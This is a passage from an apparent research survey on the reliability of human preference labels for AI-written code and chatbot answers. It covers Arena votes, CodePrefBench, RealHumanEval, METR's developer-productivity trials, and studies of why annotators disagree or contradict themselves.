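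Across 5,557 recorded sessions with web pages and games, 72% of voters' interactions lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute may be enough to discover that a button does nothing, but subtler differences take longer to find. Zhuo and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to cases in which both programs ran but handled input or errors differently. In those cases, a person's verdict depended on what they happened to try.

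### Keeping only the slower votes

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) from Arena and several universities collected 6,858 pairs of websites with votes from July 2026 and published 6,390 of them. They kept a vote only if the user had spent between 60 seconds and ten minutes with the websites, and they removed all ties. Both websites also had to build successfully and differ by at least 5% of their characters.

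The median time before a vote was 188 seconds, so these labels took some effort. That leaves about a minute and a half for each of the two websites being compared. The websites are larger than in early 2025, when each application had to fit in one file, and the median now has 14 files and 1,540 lines of code. Users may have spent less than a minute and a half on each, because the time is measured from the model's last message to the vote and includes anything else they did in between.

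A minimum time removes careless votes, but it also removes quick votes on easy pairs. If one site is plainly broken, ten seconds may be enough to choose correctly. The remaining votes could therefore come from more careful people and still agree less often with experts, because the pairs are harder.

Chi and colleagues tested how well AI judges predict the votes. Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of them from the code alone and 69.1% when it also received a recording of an AI agent using the websites. GPT 5.6 Luna gained nothing from the recordings. In a separate experiment on games, models trained on the opening frame of a recording matched 64.4% of votes, compared with 67.8% for four frames and 69.3% for all 26. Most of the gain came early, perhaps because voters form their opinion quickly or because the agent's later moves revealed little.

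Neither BigCodeArena nor the new dataset tests whether longer use gives better labels. Zhuo and colleagues have expert re-labels but do not break down agreement by how long the voter spent. Chi and colleagues recorded the times, but they have no expert re-labels, and their filter excludes the fast votes needed for a comparison. Comparing fast and slow votes directly would also be misleading, because people take longer over close pairs. A fair test would randomly assign voters to a short or long minimum time on the same pairs, and have experts label those pairs without knowing which votes came from which group.

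## CodePrefBench: careful developer choices against known right answers

The checks on Copilot Arena and WebDev Arena compared quick votes with experts' verdicts, but had no independent way to check those verdicts. CodePrefBench is a set of 1,364 pairs of Python programs. In most pairs, a test or measurement shows which program is better, so software developers' choices can be marked right or wrong.

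### Building pairs with a known answer

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built three kinds of pair with a known answer:

| Property | Pairs | Better program | Worse program | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | A person's reference solution | An AI model's attempt that fails a test | Running many tests |
| Efficiency | 352 | The faster of two correct solutions | The slower one | Number of processor instructions |
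| Security | 207 | GPT-4o's repair of a vulnerable program | The vulnerable program | A static analyser, which searches code for risky patterns without running it |

CodePrefBench uses only pairs with a clear winner and balances the order in which the two programs appear. By default, it also leaves out code comments, which don't affect how a program runs but can make faulty code seem correct.

Some of these answers are more certain than others. A program that fails a test is hard to defend, but which program is faster can depend on the input. In one pair, the program counted as faster looks for duplicates in a list and stops at the first one, but it copies part of the list at every step. It is faster if a duplicate comes early, but a developer who imagined a list without duplicates could reasonably have chosen the other program. A static analyser can also flag code that is harmless in context,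 such as an outdated hash function used only to detect accidental changes to a file.

### How often the developers were right

Eighteen software developers took part. Two thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. They judged carefully, spending an average of 7.8 minutes each, or 23.4 person-minutes per pair.

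The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. However, Liu and colleagues gave half a point whenever the developers reached no clear verdict, so these scores are not the share of pairs the developers got right. The paper also reports how much of each score is uncertain, which makes it possible to separate the outcomes:

| Property | Score | Right | No clear verdict | Wrong | Right when they chose |
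|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers mostly saw no difference in security between the programs. When they did choose, they were usually right, though this is based on about 54 pairs. Several AI models of 2024 scored 97% or more on the same pairs, so the differences could be detected with the right knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that general programmers lack this specialist knowledge. In one pair, all three developers chose a program that passes its input to the operating system's command line, where an attacker could add their own command. The program they rejected treats the same input as plain text.

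On correctness, the developers scored well above the best model tested, which scored 68.9%. On efficiency, the best model scored 81.2%, higher than the developers. These comparisons are from 2024, so they don't show how developers compare with current models.

The correctness figure may somewhat overstate how well developers can spot bugs. In every correctness pair, a person wrote the right program and an AI model wrote the wrong one, so a developer who recognised the style of AI code could have guessed the answer without finding the bug.

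The three developers also sometimes all made the same mistake, which a majority vote cannot correct. One task involved counting lower-case letters, and all three overlooked the word "lower-case".

A quick voter who was always right would match the developers' majority choice on 93% of the correctness pairs that had one, but on only 78% of such efficiency pairs. Some of the disagreement between quick voters and experts in the earlier checks must therefore come from the experts' mistakes.

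### Why confidence is a poor filter

A common way to clean up labels is to ask people how sure they are and drop the doubtful answers. Here that would have removed nothing:

| Stated confidence | Efficiency | Security | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 11.3% | 19.2% | 31.8% |
| High | 88.7% | 80.8% | 68.2% |
| Low | none | none | none |

A stricter filter could keep only the labels given with "very high" confidence, but that would discard 89% of the efficiency labels. A company would have to collect about 8,850 efficiency labels to keep 1,000. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the "very high" labels were more accurate, so the company might gain nothing for the extra expense.

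The researchers were surprised that developers were more confident about security than about efficiency, given the low security score. But on pairs where the developers chose a winner, accuracy and confidence were both highest for correctness, followed by security and then efficiency. Confidence may therefore help show which kinds of question are hard. With only three categories, though, the match could easily be luck, and the developers were also confident about security pairs that they wrongly called equal.

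A newer experiment looked at individual answers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, judged whether assertions written by an AI model were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result is as it should be. Each question showed a working function and one assertion, and the programmers took a little over two minutes per question on average.

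The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. The most extreme case was a function that returned the elements two lists had in common. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it could fail when a list contained a repeated element.

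When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, average confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment, but accuracy was no higher and may have been lower. A labeller who reads a fluent but incomplete explanation beside a piece of code could easily react the same way.

The programmers judged one assertion at a time, and the problem may be less severe when people compare pairs. Someone who tends to accept whatever looks plausible will do so for both programs, and comparing them may then reveal the difference. But the same tendency could also lead that person to call two programs equal when one is faulty, as the developers often did when judging security.

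If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, filtering by it shrinks the dataset without improving it. This fits OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, where leaving out low-confidence labels did not improve the reward model. A more direct check is to mix in some pairs with known answers, as CodePrefBench makes possible, and measure how often each labeller gets them right. Response time is also worth recording. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one, though this doesn't show that making people wait would make them more accurate.

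### When both programs work

The remaining 145 pairs in CodePrefBench have no known right answer, like much of what evaluators want to know about code. Liu and colleagues started with 309 programming tasks, had an AI model write eight solutions to each, and took the two that differed most. Three developers then each chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw a tie. Fewer than half of the tasks yielded a pair on which the developers' choices did not conflict, so this part of the benchmark scores models on the pairs developers agree on most easily.

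Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The solutions in each pair differed mainly in one respect: the amount of commenting, the division into functions, readability, or how quickly running time and memory use grow with input size. The 73 experts saw labels describing the difference. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strong preference for the first program) to 5 (strong preference for the second).

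Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random. The average difference was 1.49 for readability, where they agreed most, and 1.93 for commenting. Even for computational complexity, where one might expect a clear winner, it was 1.67. Each expert may have had a consistent taste that others didn't share, so these differences don't necessarily mean the experts were careless. But an expert's re-label of such a pair depends heavily on which expert gives it.

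Experienced developers also differ on how good code has to be. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 47 changes written by people, without knowing who or what had written them. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%.

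With 47 changes, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use, and a project's standards can change over time. On average they rated the changes 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small remaining improvements, much like the disputes about ties on WebDev Arena.

### What a careful label costs

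Liu and colleagues estimate that one majority verdict costs $6.10, based on 23.4 minutes of work at California's minimum wage. Developers usually earn more. At $60 an hour, the same work would cost $23.40.

In that time, one person could cast about 200 votes at Copilot Arena's median of seven seconds. For ranking two closely matched models, the quick votes could be the better buy. By the earlier formula for random error, 200 quick votes, each right with probability q, would carry as much information as one perfect verdict once

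200 × (2q − 1)² = 1, which gives q = 0.535.

Quick votes that were right only 54% of the time would therefore be worth the same labour, if their errors were random and each vote was on a different pair. Careful labels are better when hurried voters' errors tend to go in the same direction, or when the verdict on a particular pair matters, for example because it will be the answer in a test.

Neither this calculation nor CodePrefBench's scores show how accurate seven-second votes are. The engineers who reviewed Copilot Arena's votes and other coding votes for Mittal and colleagues agreed with the original users on 73% of pairs. That figure measures agreement between people on pairs that may have had no right answer, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's 93% accuracy on CodePrefBench. For example, a user who picks a slower completion because it is easier to read hasn't made a mistake.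 The 93% also covers only short, self-contained functions and leaves out the pairs on which the panel reached no verdict. To measure the effect of haste, researchers could give some developers ten seconds for each CodePrefBench pair and others as long as they like.

Code can also pass tests without being what a developer wants. METR had the same maintainers review changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the human-written ones.

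### What votes on code reward

If votes reflect more than correctness, measuring something else as well should help predict them. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed in *SWE-IF* that the missing part is instruction following. For example, if a user asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a "for" loop, a recursive function may pass every test and still not be what the user asked for.

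They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length or a required format for documentation, and added them to problems from two existing benchmarks. One benchmark contains everyday programming tasks, the other contest problems. They tested up to 31 models and compared the results with the models' ratings on LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, which came from more than 800,000 votes on coding requests. For each model they calculated

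combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

and tried values of α from 0 to 1. The combined score matched the votes better than either part alone. On everyday tasks, the best α was 0.4 for Pearson correlation, which takes account of the distances between ratings, and 0.7 for Spearman correlation. The best mixtures for contest problems were similar.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because the search over α includes 0 and 1, so the best mixture can't do worse than either score alone on the models used to choose it. A stronger test would choose α on some models and check it on others. The weights also don't show how much voters care about each quality, because the two scores vary by different amounts. On everyday tasks, the gap between the best and worst models was 24 points for instruction following and 15 for correctness, so with α at 0.4 the two contribute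 about equally to the differences between models.

When Zhong and colleagues also compared the two parts separately, instruction following was the better predictor of the models' ranking on everyday tasks, and correctness was the better predictor on contest problems. They conclude that users value different things in the two settings. But the ratings came from the same pool of coding votes both times, and only the benchmark changed. A simpler explanation is that the everyday tasks barely separate the models on correctness, since 29 of the 31 models solved between 44% and 53% of them, and GPT-5 solved fewer than the older GPT-4o. Results on the contest problems ranged from 22% to 85%, so correctness had more chance to predict the ranking.

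The comparison also uses leaderboard results, not individual votes. Models that follow instructions well may win votes for other reasons, such as clearer explanations, and the voters had not asked for the instructions in the test. Finding out what voters reward would require having them choose between a program that works but ignores an instruction and one that follows the instruction but fails a test.

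## RealHumanEval: what programmers accept against what helps them finish

The developers in CodePrefBench chose between programs they never had to use. In real work, a programmer may accept code because it looks right and then spend ten minutes finding out why it fails. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded both what programmers accepted from an AI model and how quickly they finished their tasks with its help.

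### The experiment

The researchers built a browser-based code editor and recruited people through university mailing lists and social media. They analysed data from 243 participants, of whom about 80% were computer science students and only 11% worked in software development. The experiment uses measured performance as its standard of comparison, so it doesn't depend on anyone's considered judgement.

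Each participant worked under one condition. A control group of 39 had no AI, and roughly 25 to 35 people used each of seven models. Three of the models suggested code at the cursor whenever the participant paused for two seconds, and participants could press Tab to accept it. The other four answered questions in a chat window, from which participants could copy code. Meta's CodeLlama-7b, its larger CodeLlama-34b and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each appeared in both forms, while GPT-4o appeared only as a chat model.

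Participants had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could from one of five sets, drawn from a pool of 17 tasks. Some tasks were interview-style puzzles, some involved reshaping a table of data, and others involved changing existing code. A task counted as finished when the code passed hidden tests. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, because in ordinary work an assistant has no direct access to what the programmer has in mind. Altogether, participants finished 888 tasks, saw 5,204 suggestions and sent 1,055 chat messages.

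Accepting a suggestion or copying from a chat implies a preference, but neither is a pairwise label, because the participant saw one output at a time and compared it with whatever they would otherwise have written. A low acceptance rate can mean that the suggestions were bad, that the programmer already knew what to type, or that the suggestions arrived at awkward moments. Copilot Arena's votes are choices between two outputs, but its researchers did not measure whether the chosen code helped anyone finish their task.

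### Speed and preference by model

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table shows how that time changed with each type of model, combining the autocomplete and chat versions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect on speed. Mozannar and colleagues counted values below 0.05 as significant.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
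|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster (p = 0.04) | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster (p = 0.12) | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds faster (p = 0.10) | none shown | not reported | 6.9 |

Only the time saving with GPT-3.5 is significant. No model significantly changed the number of tasks participants finished, although those using GPT-3.5 finished the most and those using CodeLlama-7b the fewest. The researchers suspect 35 minutes was too short for the time savings to add up to an extra task.

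The clearest difference between two models was in chat, where participants with CodeLlama-34b finished a task 22.8% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Participants with GPT-3.5 were another 8.3% faster, but that interval runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

CodeLlama-34b therefore seems to have been the more useful CodeLlama model, yet participants accepted fewer of its suggestions, copied from it less and rated it lower. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers accept and copy more from models they find helpful, but don't necessarily perform better with them. Participants also rated chat much more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001), although they performed about equally well with both.

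### How far the mismatch goes

Preference and speed both rank GPT-3.5 first among the three models, but they disagree on the order of CodeLlama-34b and CodeLlama-7b. The difference in acceptance between those two, 5% against 9%, is not significant (p = 0.19), and neither are the differences in copying. The results show that preference can fail to follow speed, but three models are far too few to estimate how often it does.

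The evidence for a difference in acceptance between GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b is much stronger (p < 0.001). Participants accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's, but saved only 14 seconds more per task. However, the acceptance rates come from autocomplete alone, while the times also include chat, and the study was too small to rule out a larger difference in speed.

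Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. In responses from its autocomplete users, 54% mentioned that it ignored the context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions imported packages the program had already imported, and one ended in text that wasn't Python. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. An irritating model may still be useful if programmers can dismiss its bad suggestions quickly.

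People could also request a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut, and they were three to ten times as likely to accept one they had requested. For requested suggestions, CodeLlama-34b appeared to do *better* than CodeLlama-7b, matching the order for speed. Much of the apparent mismatch may therefore come from suggestions that interrupted people. If so, the acceptance rate partly measures the timing of suggestions.

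The share of accepted suggestions that programmers kept also matched their speed better than the acceptance rate did. RealHumanEval checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. This supports tracking how long accepted code lasts, but people who accept only one suggestion in twenty may be picking the best ones, which would survive longer whichever model wrote them.

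### Code that looks easy to fix

Programmers can have good reasons to like code that doesn't work. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 experienced programmers at a large technology company to judge AI-written solutions to short Python problems. The programmers saw each solution beside a correct one written by a person. They rated whether the two did the same thing, how useful the AI's code would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix.

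The researchers kept the ratings from 46 programmers. Rated usefulness correlated at 0.94 with how little effort the code seemed to need (95% interval 0.92 to 0.95) and at 0.87 with how accurate it seemed (0.84 to 0.90). Of 213 solutions that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90, or 42%, as at least somewhat useful. One of these counted even and odd digits and needed only a short addition to take the absolute value of its input. Passing the tests was still a good sign that programmers would find the code useful, since they rated only 2 of 77 working solutions below somewhat useful.

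A developer may therefore have good reason to pick a nearly correct program with a clear structure over a working one that is hard to adapt, even though a test-based benchmark would count that choice as an error.

But these programmers only predicted the effort and didn't edit the code. They also had a correct solution in front of them, which makes it much easier to see what needs fixing. A programmer without one may not notice the fault, as happened with about half of the incorrect assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The correlation of 0.94 is also less striking than it looks, because "a useful starting point" and "little left to fix" are close to the same question, and each person answered one directly after the other. A measured stand-in for effort, the similarity between the AI's code and the correct solution, correlated with usefulness at only 0.48. The 42% also doesn't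 apply to everyday coding, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems on which similarity and test results disagreed.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

If people like code that seems to save effort, it matters whether they can tell how much it saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

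| Change in time when developers could use AI | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

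The measured times came from the developers' own logs of their hours on each task. Becker and colleagues checked some of the logs against screen recordings, and other ways of calculating the result also showed a slowdown. The developers' overall impression therefore contradicted the pattern in their own logs.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in Cursor, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean up its code. Yet 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have been trading speed for ease. That preference is legitimate, but a company would be wrong to treat it as evidence of faster work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares chatbots with coding agents, which can edit files and run commands by themselves. It reports a similar trade-off, in which users preferred the agents even though they recognised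 that they understood the code less well.

Acceptance also seems to track how productive programmers feel when they use commercial tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites research on users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which perceived productivity correlated most strongly with the share of suggestions people accepted. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites similar surveys and cautions that what developers report need not match what they ship. In a company survey described in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), developers were highly satisfied with their coding assistants but reported only modest time savings.

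METR's result doesn't show that AI usually slows programmers down, because its developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for the AI to add, and several experiments with other people and tasks have found faster work. For preference labels, the important finding is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how much developers thought AI had sped them up and its measured effect. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 papers on AI coding assistants, found a weaker version of this pattern. Positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective measurements, though the two kinds of result often came from different studies.

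### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time taken by either group.

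METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

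The follow-up doesn't repeat the comparison of developers' estimates with measured times. Some participants reported very large speed-ups, but METR warns that such reports can be unreliable. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. That would mean 67% less time per task, a much larger reduction than even the favourable end of the interval for the returning developers.

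The survey covered different people and slightly later tools, so the two figures can't be subtracted from each other. Respondents may also have been thinking of tasks they wouldn't have attempted without AI, such as building a dashboard. METR's staff, who were more familiar with the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the gap made them more accurate, but it may also have made them too cautious. As far as METR knows, only the 2025 trial has compared beliefs with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, so the 40-point estimate comes from just 16 developers.

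### What a pairwise version would need

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between two outputs, which neither RealHumanEval nor METR's trials did. For each of 300 maths and trivia questions, AI models wrote two step-by-step plans for finding the answer. A participant picked the plan that seemed more helpful, or called a tie, and then had to follow one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers could therefore see how people did with plans they had rejected as well as plans they had chosen.

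The majority picked the more helpful plan for 52% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, little better than guessing. In one trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his "major films". The preferred wording led five people to search for that phrase and land on the wrong page. Only 67% of those who followed this plan answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who followed the other.

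These percentages probably understate how good the picks were. Only about seven people followed each plan on average, so the labels for which plan was more helpful also contain random error. If those labels were right 70% of the time, agreement of 55.7% would mean the picks were right about 64% of the time. A comparison within the experiment avoids this problem. Balepur and colleagues found that people were rarely faster or more accurate with the plan they had picked than with the one they had rejected, which is hard to explain if they were good at predicting what would help them.

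An experiment on code could follow the same steps. A developer would read a task, see a first attempt from each of two models in random order, and pick one or call a tie. A coin flip would then assign the developer one of the two models, and they would continue from that model's attempt with its help. If quick choices predict usefulness, developers should finish sooner and their code should pass more tests when they are assigned the model they picked. Varying the time limit on choosing would show whether careful choices predict usefulness better.

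Such an experiment would have to be large. Completion times in RealHumanEval had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If that describes the differences between participants, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d seconds between two models requires about

n = 2 × (2.8 × 153 / d)²

people per model. For a difference of 60 seconds, n is about 100. For the 14 seconds between GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b, it is nearly 1,900. Having each developer do several tasks with each model would reduce these numbers, because fast and slow workers would then count equally for both. The experiment would also need many more than three models to show whether a ranking by votes matches a ranking by time saved.

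Some developers would resent continuing from the attempt they rejected, and might work more slowly or give up. That would make their choices look more predictive than they are. METR had a related problem when one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The researchers would need to count abandoned tasks and check whether people gave up more often when the coin flip assigned them the attempt they had rejected.

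The tasks and models would also have to be newer. RealHumanEval's participants took about six minutes per task with models from 2024 or earlier, and its suggestions ended at a random length, so they were often incomplete. Programmers now give AI much larger pieces of work. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for the changes made by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the changes made on 8% of the contributors' working days were estimated at more than 24 hours of work each day, up from 2% of days a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because people would build less, or build differently, without AI.

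With changes of that size, a developer may not discover a poor choice until another person reviews the code or someone modifies it months later. METR's 2025 trial included the time developers spent on reviewers' requests. This averaged 15 minutes per task with AI and 9 without, but the difference was not significant. A pairwise experiment should count that time too, and ideally have a different developer extend the finished code.

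## MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and repeated questions: when annotators disagree

Many requests have no correct answer to check or finishing time to measure, so an evaluator who doubts a label can only ask more people. If they disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, they may want different things, or the same person might answer differently on another day. Chatbot Arena has only one vote on each pair of answers, so its votes can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

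### Two datasets with several labels per pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets with several labels for each pair of answers. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each pair labelled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Labellers could prefer either answer slightly or significantly, or call a tie.

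NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers. Three to five labellers scored both answers in each pair for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

Since these preferences have strengths, the researchers used a weighted version of kappa. It places the labels on a scale, here from −2 (A is significantly better) through 0 (a tie) to 2 (B is significantly better). The penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two labels. A tie against a slight preference costs 1, two opposite slight preferences cost 4, and two opposite significant preferences cost 16. Then

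weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the average penalties were still 73% and 61% of what chance would produce. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 when NVIDIA's labellers compared the HelpSteer2 answers directly. This fits the earlier evidence that people are more consistent when they choose than when they score, but the direct comparison also used a different scale that didn't allow ties.

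Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if the labellers disagreed about which answer they preferred, unless all of them chose a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's are diverging. These include the 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's in which each answer had at least one labeller who significantly preferred it.

These shares don't by themselves show that people have different tastes. One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, and four people who each pick the better answer 90% of the time would disagree on 34% of pairs. Three such people would disagree on 27%.

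### Why the labellers disagreed

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement gave kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
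| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other imitates a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? One answer has 356 words, the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two kinds of hot pot, arranged by feature or by kind | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
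| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment of pets, the other lists "acceptable" methods | 16% | 0% |
| Ability | One answer calls a garbled sum impossible to evaluate, the other tries to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps design a game about overthrowing the US government, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
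| Two ways of refusing | Two different objections to a question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | Asked how to find a generator of a mathematical group, one answer suggests a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

When a request is unclear, both answers may be right under different readings, and only the person who wrote the request can say which reading they meant. Labellers would still disagree over length, format, artistic taste and complexity even if the request were clear. Disagreements about refusals are often about what an AI model should be willing to do. Only the last row contains plain mistakes, and these are in the answers. Some labellers may have missed them or considered them unimportant.

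Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not labellers' errors. They find that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. But the researchers saw only the answers and the labels. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so researchers can usually find a reasonable cause for a disagreement, even if a labeller clicked at random. These factors show where people could reasonably differ, but to find out whether a labeller really holds a preference, a researcher has to ask them the same question again.

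### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared chatbot answers written with and without personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining cases, they may have judged the pair a tie the second time rather than reversed their choice.

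Suppose each person has a fixed preference on every pair. Under the independent-error model, people who repeat 68% of their choices choose according to that preference 80% of the time. Two people with identical preferences and this same reliability would also agree on only 68% of pairs, which is close to the 72% agreement between labellers in OpenAI's 2020 project. Inconsistency in each person's choices could therefore explain much of the disagreement between people, even if their tastes were the same. However, the 68% repeat rate comes from ten people, and even if the 75 judgements were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 57% to 77%.

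People can be much more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale, and each later rated three of the pairs again with the order reversed. None of the repeated ratings differed from the original by more than one point. These labellers worked from written definitions of each point on the scale and saw the repeats in the same session, so they had less reason to change their minds and a better chance of remembering their first ratings.

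Asking for reasons is a weaker check than repeating the question. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised a rejected answer as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors. A plausible written reason is therefore poor evidence of a firm preference. The experiment doesn't show that people would have chosen differently a second time, because the page didn't show both answers together.

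### Repeated and reworded questions

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the broader argument that developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should check whether people's responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Their evidence comes from scores on a 100-point scale, not pairwise labels.

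The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers. The researchers looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. Only 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. In the other 92, some of the difference in scores may have been justified because the exchanges weren't identical. Among the 44, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

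Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 were "non-attitudes", scores that didn't reflect a real preference. In another 14, they thought people had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four cases to misreading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

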